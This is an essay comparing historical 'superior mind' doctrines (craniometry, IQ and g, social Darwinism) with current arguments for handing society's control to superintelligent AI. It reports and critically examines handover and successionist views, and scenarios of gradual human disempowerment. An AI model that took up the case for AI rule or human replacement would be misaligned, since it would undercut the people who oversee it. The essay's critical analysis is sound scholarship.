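# Scientific arguments for rule by superior minds, from social Darwinism to AI

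## The argument and its background

In late 2026 a dispute over "handover" broke out in and around the AI industry. Handover means deliberately giving AI lasting control over society's direction while humanity survives. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reported that many people in San Francisco count it among the better outcomes. The heads of two leading AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, publicly rejected the idea that November, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing suggests he favors it.

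For about two centuries, writers have argued, in the language of whatever science was respected at the time, that people with abler minds should govern the rest or take their place. Some arguments for handing authority to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, have much the same form. That similarity alone doesn't show whether the AI arguments are sound. The older arguments failed partly because their claims about human groups were false, but the corresponding claim about machines would be true if a machine really did outthink everyone.

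### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Minds form a scale, from lower to higher.
2. Nature or history favours the higher minds.
3. Nobody can stop this.
4. The higher minds would rule better, or their existence is worth more.
5. So the rest should yield, either by accepting rule or by making way.

Few real arguments use all five steps. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) recounts Aristotle's view that reason marks some people out to rule from birth, and that those who lack it do better under a master. His argument contains a ranking, a promise of better rule and a conclusion, but it needed no forecast because the hierarchy he was defending already existed. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics", also ranked people, but he wanted to influence who had children so that those he thought superior would prevail sooner,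 and an outcome that needs such a policy is hardly unstoppable.

Some people in the AI industry rely almost entirely on step 3. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The word "consensus" calls for some caution, because Ball detests the view he was describing and *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) presents the lecture as his own opinion and not necessarily his employer's. But Teslo heard the same attitude directly from an employee of a big AI lab, who told her that he did not prefer permanent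 rule by AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point".

The blogger Scott Alexander's argument doesn't depend on evolution or inevitability. In the passage Teslo quotes, he would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided that people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals matched their values. He relies on the first half of step 4, with that condition added. An objection therefore has to address a step that the particular argument uses. Proof that evolution has no direction would undermine a Victorian's belief in racial progress but would not affect Alexander's argument.

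Steps 1 to 3 describe how things are or will be, while step 5 is a claim about what people should do. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morals move from the first kind of statement to the second without explaining how. Facts alone do not entail what anyone should do, and philosophers now call this the is–ought gap. If one surgeon knows more about hearts than anybody else in the hospital, it does not follow that she should decide whether a particular patient has an operation. That conclusion needs another premise, such as that whoever knows most about a decision should make it. Medicine mostly rejects that premise, since the surgeon advises and the patient consents. The argument is valid once the premise is added, so the is–ought gap does not refute it, but anyone who makes the argument has to state a value and defend it.

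Step 4 depends on values, although its first half can look like a purely factual claim. Observers could test whether an AI government lowered child mortality or prevented wars, but somebody would still have to choose those measures and decide whether good government makes up for the loss of self-government. This point is central to Amodei's reply to his critics. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

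### Four different conclusions

"Yield" in step 5 is vague, and people who argue about AI often confuse four conclusions. The mildest is delegation, which means letting an AI decide within set limits, with authority that people can withdraw. The second is legal protection, which means giving AI systems rights that courts will enforce. The third is handover, as defined above, and the fourth is replacement, in which AI takes humanity's place altogether. Successionism is the view that replacement would be good, or at least acceptable.

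Delegation does not commit anyone to legal protection. A passenger in a self-driving car lets software steer but has not agreed that the car may own property or sue. Delegation also does not amount to handover. Amodei defends letting AI carry out whole tasks, and Castro gives his examples: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He would slow or stop automation in some cases, such as severe job disruption, and he rejects government by AI outright.

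AIs could have legal protection without any power to govern. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, want AIs to be able to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm), as corporations already can, in order to keep humans safe. They model humans and AIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Economic rights are meant to change those incentives by making small, repeated, mutually profitable deals possible. In an earlier version of the article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they predict that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would by contrast do little to prevent conflict. A legislature could grant either kind of right without the other. In an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, the lawyer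 Matthew Scherer argues that legal personhood requires at least the ability to sue and be sued, and that most other rights can be granted or withheld one by one.

Handover does not imply replacement either, and some people accept handover because they fear replacement. Teslo's lab employee called rule by AI much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man" as the best account of the successionist impulse. Davis calls humans a "bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for the operating system. Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026, in a post about spreading superintelligence to the stars. Torres (2026) treats replacement and disempowerment as separate questions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* and notes that many readers took Musk to be endorsing replacement.

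The four positions are logically independent, but one may still lead to another in practice. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each delegation of a task can be rational while all of them together leave humans with formal authority but little effective control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, goes further and says he knows of no plan for avoiding handover that is less doomed than handover itself, except not building superintelligence. These are predictions about where a policy leads, and someone who favours delegation can consistently reject them. But it isn't enough to reply that delegation by definition can be withdrawn, because Fortunato doubts that people could still withdraw it after years of dependence.

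### The older doctrines

The dates below mark a beginning or a well-known statement. Several of the doctrines overlapped for decades.

- 4th century BC, natural slavery: Aristotle argues that people who lack reason are slaves by nature.
- From about 1800, phrenology: Franz Joseph Gall and his followers claim to read mental faculties from the bumps of the skull.
- From the 1830s, craniometry: Samuel George Morton, and later Paul Broca, measure skulls and take size as a sign of mental ability.
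- From the 1860s, social Darwinism: a label, mostly from critics, for justifying social hierarchy or conflict by natural selection.
- 1883, eugenics: Galton names what becomes a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who has children.
- 1919, colonial trusteeship: the Covenant of the League of Nations places peoples judged unready for self-government under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", for their own benefit.

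This list has a long gap after Aristotle. Cave argues that for most of the next two thousand years, Europeans valued piety above mental aptitude and justified power by divine or inherited right. He dates the return of the argument from mental superiority to the seventeenth century and gives two political reasons for it. Republicans wanted a replacement for hereditary rank, which Thomas Jefferson would later find in a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents, and colonial powers wanted a justification for conquest. The colonial use is older than Cave's date, since Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda drew on Aristotle in 1550 to defend Spain's wars in the Americas. The same argument thus helped to attack one hierarchy and build another. It had also served opposing purposes in ancient Greece, where Plato used it to propose a radical new state ruled by philosopher-kings and Aristotle, a generation later,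 used it to defend the order he lived in.

Cave also writes that craniometry had collapsed by the middle of the nineteenth century. That looks too early, since Broca founded the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1859 and continued measuring skulls into the 1870s.

### What "pseudo-scientific" can mean

People now call most of these doctrines pseudo-scientific, a word that covers different kinds of fault. Sometimes the data are false, as when phrenologists claimed that the contours of the skull track a person's character. An argument can also fail when its data are accurate. A craniometrist might measure a skull's volume correctly and still be wrong to infer intelligence from volume, and a right to govern from intelligence.

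A third fault is to use words that present a value judgement as a finding. In defining eugenics, Galton wrote of "the more suitable races or strains of blood", as if he had measured suitability. The word "intelligence" can lead to the same mistake. Cave argues that intelligence is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the goal of building generally intelligent machines, likewise argues that judging how intelligent a behaviour is always involves judging how desirable it is. This does not make intelligence tests worthless, and Cave neither takes a side on the science of general intelligence nor wants to abandon the word. But someone who argues from "more intelligent" to "better" may already have assumed "better" in calling something more intelligent.

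More accurate measurement corrects only the first of these faults. This matters for AI, where the measurements may well be sound. If a system outscores every human expert on a fair test, critics of AI authority gain nothing by disputing the score. They have to examine what supporters of AI authority infer from the score and what values those supporters have built into their terms.

Much of this work was also mainstream science in its day. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) names genetics, statistics and psychology as fields that helped refine eugenics and put it into practice. Lewis Terman of Stanford turned a French test for finding children in need of special education into the Stanford-Binet intelligence test. Carl Brigham of Princeton drew on wartime tests of 1.75 million people in the US Army to rank European "race groups" by intelligence in 1923. Readers in the 1920s who trusted good universities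 and large samples had good reason to trust Brigham, but he later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. Professional standing is likewise a poor test of arguments about AI.

### Machines as the higher minds

The idea that the superior minds might be machines appeared within four years of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace it to "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter that Samuel Butler, later a novelist, published under a pseudonym in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected machines to treat humans kindly because they would need humans to feed and repair them,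 and he thought humans would probably be better off under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in their present wild state.

Butler's letter contains roughly the first four steps of the argument, yet he ends it by calling for war to the death against the machines. He was a satirist, and it would be a mistake to read this as a serious proposal, but it does show how little the first four steps commit anyone to the fifth. In later work he kept the same basic observation but changed his verdict. In 1865 he treated machines as extensions of the human body that improve the species. By 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*, they had become something like parasites, evolving at the expense of people whose own bodies might waste away from disuse.

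Others soon took up the theme. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, described a learning machine to a Cambridge discussion club. The machine could make slightly varied copies of itself, so natural selection would act on its descendants. George Eliot wrote about self-reproducing machines in 1879. John W. Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution" is an early statement of successionism. In it, the last two humans console themselves that the machines, as the children of men, will go on.

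Taylor and Dorin's survey runs to the 1950s and relies mainly on works in English. Most of the writers it covers saw the evolution of ever more intelligent machines as inevitable. Butler and the physicist J. D. Bernal thought that people could probably keep control only by giving up technological development altogether. Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* gave English the word "robot", was the only one to engage much with a less drastic possibility, that humans might control how the machines reproduce. In the play, the secret formula for making new robots is the only thing the besieged humans have left to bargain with.

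## Ranking minds on a single scale

To rank groups by mental ability, a researcher must choose a measure of it, apply that measure to many individuals, calculate one figure for each group and put the figures in order. The researcher can do all of this accurately and still produce a ranking that means very little. Samuel Morton's measurements of skulls are the best-studied case.

### Morton's skulls

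Morton, a Philadelphia physician, collected nearly a thousand human skulls in the 1830s and 1840s and sorted them into five races. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he and an assistant estimated brain size by filling each skull's braincase with pepper seed and recording how much it held. The averages were 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians", 83 for "Mongolians", 81 for "Malays", 80 for Native Americans and 78 for "Ethiopians", his word for Africans. Seed is light and packs down, so the results varied, and Morton switched to lead shot. His final figures, from 1849, were 92 for Caucasians, 83 for Africans and 79 for Native Americans, so Africans now ranked above Native Americans. Defenders of slavery still valued the work. According to Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism*, when Morton died, a Charleston medical journal thanked him for "giving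 to the Negro his true position as an inferior race".

In 1978, and again in his book *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias. He compared Morton's seed measurements with the shot measurements, which he accepted as accurate. By his reconstruction, switching from seed to shot had raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American average by 2.2 and the Caucasian average by 1.8. He reasoned that if seed had just been imprecise, all three averages should have shifted by about the same amount. Gould imagined Morton filling a large African skull loosely and pushing extra seed into a small Caucasian one with his thumb.

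Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. Only seven of his figures were clearly wrong, and the errors did not favour Caucasians. The three skulls he had overestimated most were ones he classed as African or Native American. But Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, pointed out that the remeasurement could not settle whether Morton was biased, because it confirmed his lead-shot measurements, which Gould had never doubted.

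Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, found some of the missing seed measurements of individual skulls in Morton's handwriting, in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. For skulls that Morton had measured with both seed and shot, the average shift was 1.9 cubic inches for Africans and 3.4 for Caucasians, the reverse of what Gould's charge predicts. The African figure comes from only five skulls, and much of the seed data is still lost. Mitchell also offers a better explanation for Gould's numbers. Morton had borrowed many of the skulls he measured in 1839 and never measured them again, so Gould was comparing averages from different sets of skulls.

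Morton's measurements therefore look sound, but his conclusions don't. In 1836, three years before *Crania Americana*, the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann published a similar study of 248 skulls, using the weight of millet seed each one held. He didn't calculate averages by race, but the averages from his tables are highest for Caucasians, at 39.6 ounces, and lowest for Africans, at 37.2, much as in Morton's first ranking. Tiedemann instead compared the ranges, which ran from about 28 to 57 ounces for Caucasians and from about 25 to 54 for Africans. He concluded that nothing in anatomy justified placing Africans below Europeans in intellect or morals, and he condemned the slave trade.

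Neither man explained his choice of statistic. Tiedemann too claimed more than his data supported, because overlapping ranges do not prove that two averages are equal. The overlap does show that race is a poor predictor of skull size. Lewis and colleagues note that differences in average skull volume mostly follow climate, and that Native American peoples, who lived at every latitude, cover the full range of human averages. A single average for all of them therefore depends heavily on which peoples' skulls the collector happened to receive.

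The larger problem was inferring intelligence from skull volume, which better measurements of volume could not justify. Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton himself equated the two. Mitchell observes that Morton's opinions of the races' mental abilities matched his ranking of their skulls fairly closely, and his admirers in Charleston certainly took larger skulls as a sign of greater intelligence.

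### From a school test to inborn worth

Intelligence tests seemed to close that gap, because they measured mental performance directly. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first one in Paris in 1905. According to *Making Intelligence* (2022), a comparison of the values built into IQ tests and AI benchmarks, its purpose was to help institutions identify pupils with learning difficulties. A child worked through short tasks of increasing difficulty and received a "mental age", the age at which a typical child did equally well. Binet objected to treating a low score as permanent.

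Other psychologists turned the result into a rank. William Stern, in Germany, proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Lewis Terman multiplied the answer by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical eight-year-old had an intelligence quotient, or IQ, of 80. Psychologists could use the quotient to compare children of different ages, but it didn't show which tasks a child had failed or why.

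Henry Goddard, who ran the research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for people then called feeble-minded, brought Binet's test to the United States in 1908. He believed intelligence was a single inherited quantity, and he coined the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. His assistants tested immigrants at Ellis Island, and in 1917 he reported that about four in five of those tested in several national groups were feeble-minded. The samples were small and hand-picked, and the immigrants had just crossed the Atlantic in steerage and answered through interpreters.

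During the First World War, Goddard, Terman and others persuaded the US Army to test its recruits' intelligence. One multiple-choice question asked whether Crisco was a medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food, which a recent arrival from Sicily might not know. Carl Brigham used the Army data for his 1923 ranking of European "race groups", with "Nordics" at the top. In the same data, immigrants scored higher the longer they had lived in America, and those with twenty years' residence did about as well as men born there. The obvious explanation is that immigrants learn English and American habits, but Brigham proposed that earlier immigrants had come from better stock. He had assumed that the tests measured something inborn, and he treated evidence against that assumption as further evidence of racial difference.

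The journalist Walter Lippmann had already attacked this kind of reasoning in a series of articles in *The New Republic* in late 1922. Popular writers were claiming, based on the Army results, that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen. Lippmann replied that the average adult could not be less intelligent than the average adult. He argued that the figure could show only that a very large sample of men had done worse than the much smaller group Terman had used to set his standard for adults.

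Lippmann's more basic objection was that psychologists had not agreed on what intelligence was, so they guessed at suitable tasks and kept those that matched other signs of success, such as school marks. He accepted that such a test might well help a school or an army place people. But nobody had shown that it measured heredity, because every child who took it had already had years of upbringing. He feared that schools would come to treat a score as a permanent verdict on a child.

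Brigham later accepted much of this. In a 1930 article he wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between national and racial groups, and that his own study was "without foundation". He argued that people who had grown up speaking another language could not fairly be compared on tests in English, and that the Army had added together scores from sub-tests that measured different things. Congress had already passed the Immigration Act of 1924.

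### One factor or many abilities

Brigham's second reason raises the question of whether it makes sense to add up scores on different mental tasks at all, which remained after the Army tests ended. The English psychologist Charles Spearman had given the best argument for doing so. In 1904 he observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and he proposed that a single underlying quantity, the general factor or g, was responsible. The observation has held up. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that across many populations and sets of tests the correlations are overwhelmingly positive, and that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

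Spearman thought of g as something like mental energy. In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose that a mind has a large number, N, of independent small abilities, and that each test draws on a random selection of them and adds them up. A test that uses a fraction p₁ of the abilities draws on p₁N of them, and a second test draws on p₂N. On average they have p₁p₂N in common. If every ability varies equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

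r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

Take a mind with 1,000 abilities and three tests, A, B and C, that draw on fractions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Pair of tests | Abilities used by each | Shared, on average | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 500 and 300 | 150 | 0.387 |
| A and C | 500 and 200 | 100 | 0.316 |
| B and C | 300 and 200 | 60 | 0.245 |

All the correlations are positive, and they fit a single factor exactly. In a one-factor model, each test has a "loading", its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Here the loadings are 0.707, 0.548 and 0.447, the square roots of the three fractions, and multiplying them in pairs gives the last column of the table.

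Three tests are too few to check for a single factor, because one factor can fit almost any three positive correlations. Spearman's check needed four. If one factor is at work, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D should equal the correlation of A with C times that of B with D. Adding a test D that draws on a fraction of 0.4 of Thomson's imaginary mind gives 0.110 for both products. The imaginary mind therefore passes Spearman's check for a general ability, although it contains none.

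This shows that we can't tell from the pattern of scores whether Thomson or Spearman was right about real minds. *Unsocial Intelligence* likewise argues that factor analysis, the family of methods Spearman founded, can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other explanations. Later psychologists have proposed more of these explanations. In one, different abilities help each other develop during childhood, so they become correlated even though they began separately.

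Defenders of g point out that g scores predict school attainment, job performance and health, whatever causes g. When psychologists put together sets of tests independently, the resulting g scores correlate above 0.95, so the result doesn't depend much on who picks the tasks. Some researchers report a similar factor in mice, and others link g to the speed of mental processing or to a particular network in the brain. Most defenders also accept a hierarchy, with g at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, so they don't deny that people have different strengths.

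The record of prediction is strong evidence that g is a useful summary, but weaker evidence for a single cause. Sets of tests would also agree under Thomson's model, for example, since two broad sets would each draw on most of the same small abilities. Krakauer separates "psychometric" g, the statistical regularity, from "psychological" g, a real capacity that produces it. Psychometric g is comparable to a consumer price index, which summarises thousands of prices and helps to predict wage claims but doesn't raise the price of bread.

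Neither version of g supports the conclusions Goddard and Brigham wanted to draw from it. Twin studies have found that genes explain part of the variation in test scores within a population, but that finding does not explain a difference between populations raised in different conditions. A high score also doesn't measure a person's worth. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, author of an introduction to intelligence research, as saying that the tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, altruism or "many other things that we value".

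### Scores for machines

People who measure machines face the same choices, and some of them have wanted a single scale even more than the psychologists did. The best-known proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts and receives information in return, and an environment is anything it can act on, such as a game, a puzzle or a market. Their formula is

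Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect to earn in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula thus adds up the agent's success everywhere, but counts success in simple environments for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

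The formula gives some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. Legg and Hutter consider it an advantage that the measure can directly compare any two agents "on a single scale". They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate it, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Any test can only approximate it with a limited sample of environments.

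The measure's weak point is its weights, which Legg and Hutter justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on performance in decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program does. Changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but each bit halves or doubles a weight, so an environment whose description grows by 20 bits loses almost all of its influence on the total. A change of language can therefore reverse the ranking of two agents, and for this reason Hutter, writing with Jan Leike in 2015, called the measure subjective.

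Less formal definitions also depend on choices about which tasks count, and *Unsocial Intelligence* lists several. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work. A framework from researchers at Google DeepMind excludes physical tasks, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A system could rank high by one of these definitions and fail another.

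The first version of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a widely read 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about OpenAI's model GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote in 1994 and 51 colleagues signed with her. The statement calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. Gottfredson wrote it during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ, class and race, and it also asserted that racial groups differ in average IQ. A researcher can use the definition without accepting that claim, and Legg and Hutter quote it too, as a fairly mainstream view. But it describes one general capability, so a reader who starts from it will tend to take good results on many tasks as evidence of a single ability behind them, which is the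 inference that Thomson questioned.

Krakauer has tested for such a factor by treating AI models like people sitting a set of exams. Among 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in humans. This is partly because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% after he allowed for release dates. The factor also seems to have weakened. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies began to build systems specialised in reasoning. Four models are too few to establish a trend. Thomson's alternative applies here too, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which could produce the correlations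 without any common mechanism.

Even a single test can produce more than one ranking, because a score can depend on the software that gives a model the problems and collects its answers. Suppose one model scores 95% with software its maker has adapted for it but 70% with the standard software, and a rival scores 80% with the standard software. The first model ranks higher if each maker reports its best score, but lower if both models use the standard software. All three scores could be accurate. A customer who can use the adapted software has good reason to care about the 95%, but someone comparing the two models would want them tested under the same conditions.

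### What follows from a true ranking

AI scores have a sounder basis than Brigham's tables. The human rankings were largely spurious as measures of inborn worth, whereas AI's superiority in many fields is real. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and cultural bias in the questions can't explain that. Tiedemann could point out that the ranges of skull size overlapped, so that many Africans had larger skulls than many Europeans. That defence doesn't carry over to AI in chess, where there is no longer any overlap and the best human player loses to the best program.

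The philosopher Shannon Vallor nevertheless objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Speaking only of speed understates AI's mathematical abilities in 2026, but she is right that a system can be superhuman at a particular task without being superhuman overall. Calling it superhuman overall requires a list of what matters about human beings, which no benchmark provides.

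Supporters of AI authority can reply without relying on a single scale. If one candidate beats another on every test, it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. Superintelligence, as most people define it, comes close to this case because it would outdo the best humans at nearly all mental work. Criticism of g and of Legg and Hutter's weights then loses most of its force. It still applies to systems that are brilliant at some things and poor at others, and to any abilities that fall outside "nearly all". If those exceptions included judging what people would accept, they would matter a great deal to a government.

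An accurate ranking justifies some choices. Someone who wants a proof checked should take it to the system that makes the fewest mistakes, and Goddard's misuse of a test is no reason to refuse. But the ranking covers only what the tests measured, and ability tests don't measure what a system is trying to do. This omission is explicit in Legg and Hutter's formula. The agent at the top of their scale, a theoretical ideal called AIXI, pursues whatever reward its environment supplies, so the same ability would serve a good goal or a terrible one. Two systems with identical scores could govern a country in opposite ways. A system's alignment therefore needs separate evidence, and whether competence confers authority is another question.

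Cave adds a historical reason why many people take a high score to imply a claim to power. Earlier thinkers often held that every human fully possessed a mind. Once thinkers began to treat mind as a faculty that some people have more of than others, it could be used to justify rule. Colonial writers cited European machinery as proof of superior intellect, and Rudyard Kipling's phrase for colonised peoples, "half-devil and half-child", implied that they were as unable to govern themselves as children. Writing about AI still places a high value on intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, whereas even Galton thought that achievement also took zeal and hard work.

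In Cave's view, powerful AI makes people who have justified their position by superior intelligence choose between giving up that position to the machines and giving up the idea that intelligence entitled them to it.

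## Deriving a right to rule from evolution or physics

Even an accurate ranking of minds doesn't give anyone authority over anyone else. In the second half of the nineteenth century, several writers looked to nature to justify such authority. They held that the more able win the struggle for life, and that people should welcome this or at least not interfere. Critics later grouped these writers as social Darwinists. The three best known, Herbert Spencer in England, William Graham Sumner in the United States and Ernst Haeckel in Germany, disagreed about a good deal.

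### Spencer, Sumner and Haeckel

The philosopher Herbert Spencer published his main political doctrine in *Social Statics* in 1851, eight years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He held that every person should be free to do as he likes so long as he leaves others equally free, and that the state should do little except protect that freedom. He opposed state poor relief, state schools and public sanitation. He thought hardship forced people to adapt, and he called the starvation of the idle and the poverty of the incapable the decrees of "a large, far-seeing benevolence". He coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, after reading Darwin, but he relied more on an older theory, in which people improve themselves by effort and pass the improvement on to their children. In *First Principles* (1862) he tried to deduce all evolution, from the formation of planets to the growth of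 societies, from a single physical law he called the persistence of force.

Little of this supports rule by the ablest. Spencer wanted less rule by anyone, condemned colonial conquest, and expected societies organised for war to give way to societies based on voluntary exchange.

Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, said in 1879 that the only alternative to the survival of the fittest was the survival of the unfittest. He used the idea against reformers who wanted to tax hard-working people to help others. But he also invoked free competition against the rich, attacking the tariffs that protected American manufacturers, and in 1899 he denounced the annexation of the Philippines.

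Haeckel, a zoologist and Darwin's most successful populariser in Germany, came much closer to the full argument. In *History of Creation* (1868), he divided humanity into ranked species and claimed that the mental gap between the highest and lowest humans was wider than the gap between the lowest humans and the highest animals. Ten years later, when the pathologist Rudolf Virchow warned that Darwin's theory might encourage socialism, Haeckel replied that the theory was, if anything, aristocratic, because only a favoured minority survives. In *The Wonders of Life* (1904), he wrote that the lives of the peoples he ranked lowest were worth little more than those of apes, and he defended killing some incurably ill patients.

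Historians disagree about whether these men belonged to a school. In *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), Richard Hofstadter described a movement that gave American businessmen a scientific excuse for ruthless competition. Robert Bannister replied in 1979 that this movement was largely a myth, which reformers had created by calling their opponents social Darwinists. The economist Thomas Leonard similarly argued in 2009 that Hofstadter's book had made the term popular and that Spencer and Sumner owed little to Darwin. He added that many of the progressives who opposed Spencer and Sumner used biology more freely than they did, to support eugenics and immigration controls.

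Bannister and Leonard argue persuasively that social Darwinism was not a school. Almost nobody called himself a social Darwinist, and most businessmen who defended their wealth appealed to hard work, religion or economics. But some people did argue from evolution. Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate and an admirer of Spencer, wrote in 1889 that competition may be hard on the individual but is best for the race because it ensures the survival of the fittest. In 1911 the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi called war a biological necessity. The argument could still have been common without a school behind it, and it needs an answer either way.

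### What selection rewards

In biology, fitness means expected reproductive success in a given environment. It isn't a measure of merit or a fixed property of the organism. A tapeworm has no gut and hardly any brain, but it is very fit inside an intestine.

Natural selection can even make every member of a population worse off. One example is a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each payoff is a number of offspring, who behave as their parents did.

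Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x, so it earns 3x on average. A defector earns 5x + 1(1 − x), which is 4x + 1. The defector earns x + 1 more, and since x can't be negative, defectors always spread. The population's average payoff is x(3x) + (1 − x)(4x + 1), or 1 + 3x − x², which falls as x falls.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Population average |
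|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |

The share of cooperators falls from 90% to less than 1% in eight generations, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 to about 1.02. Defectors earn more than cooperators in every generation, but by the end they earn about 1 each, less than the 2.7 that cooperators earned at the start.

Selection does not always work like this. The model assumes that strangers meet only once, and cooperators can survive if individuals meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. But a single case is enough to show that we cannot infer that things are better because one type won.

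### Huxley, Moore and Kropotkin

Thomas Henry Huxley, a biologist who had fiercely defended Darwin, made much the same point without the algebra. In "Evolution and Ethics", a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1893, he complained that people take "fittest" to mean "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He observed that the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He concluded that societies make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence rather than copying it.

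The lichen example counts against step 2 of the argument, that nature favours the higher minds, because what selection favours depends on the climate. The rest of the lecture argues against step 5, that the others should yield. Huxley accepted that the struggle was real and had produced humans, but he denied that this gave them any reason to go along with it.

In an introduction he added in 1894, Huxley imagined a colony under an administrator as far above men in power and intelligence as men are above their cattle. Such a ruler might improve the colonists by selective breeding, as a gardener improves plants. Huxley rejected the scheme for real societies, partly because no human being had the intelligence to do the selecting. He wrote that the pigeons would have to be their own pigeon-fancier. That objection would no longer apply if somebody built a machine with the necessary intelligence.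 Huxley also objected that a society that weeded out its weaker members would destroy the sympathy that holds it together, and this objection would still apply.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked the link between step 2 and step 4, the claim that the higher minds would rule better or are worth more. In *Principia Ethica* (1903) he criticised Spencer for sliding from "more evolved" to "higher" and from "higher" to "better". He pointed out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive. Moore's test was to take any natural property that someone offers as the meaning of "good" and ask whether things with that property are good. If the question still makes sense, "good" can't mean the same thing as the name of that property. It makes sense to ask whether more evolved conduct is good, but not whether a bachelor is unmarried.

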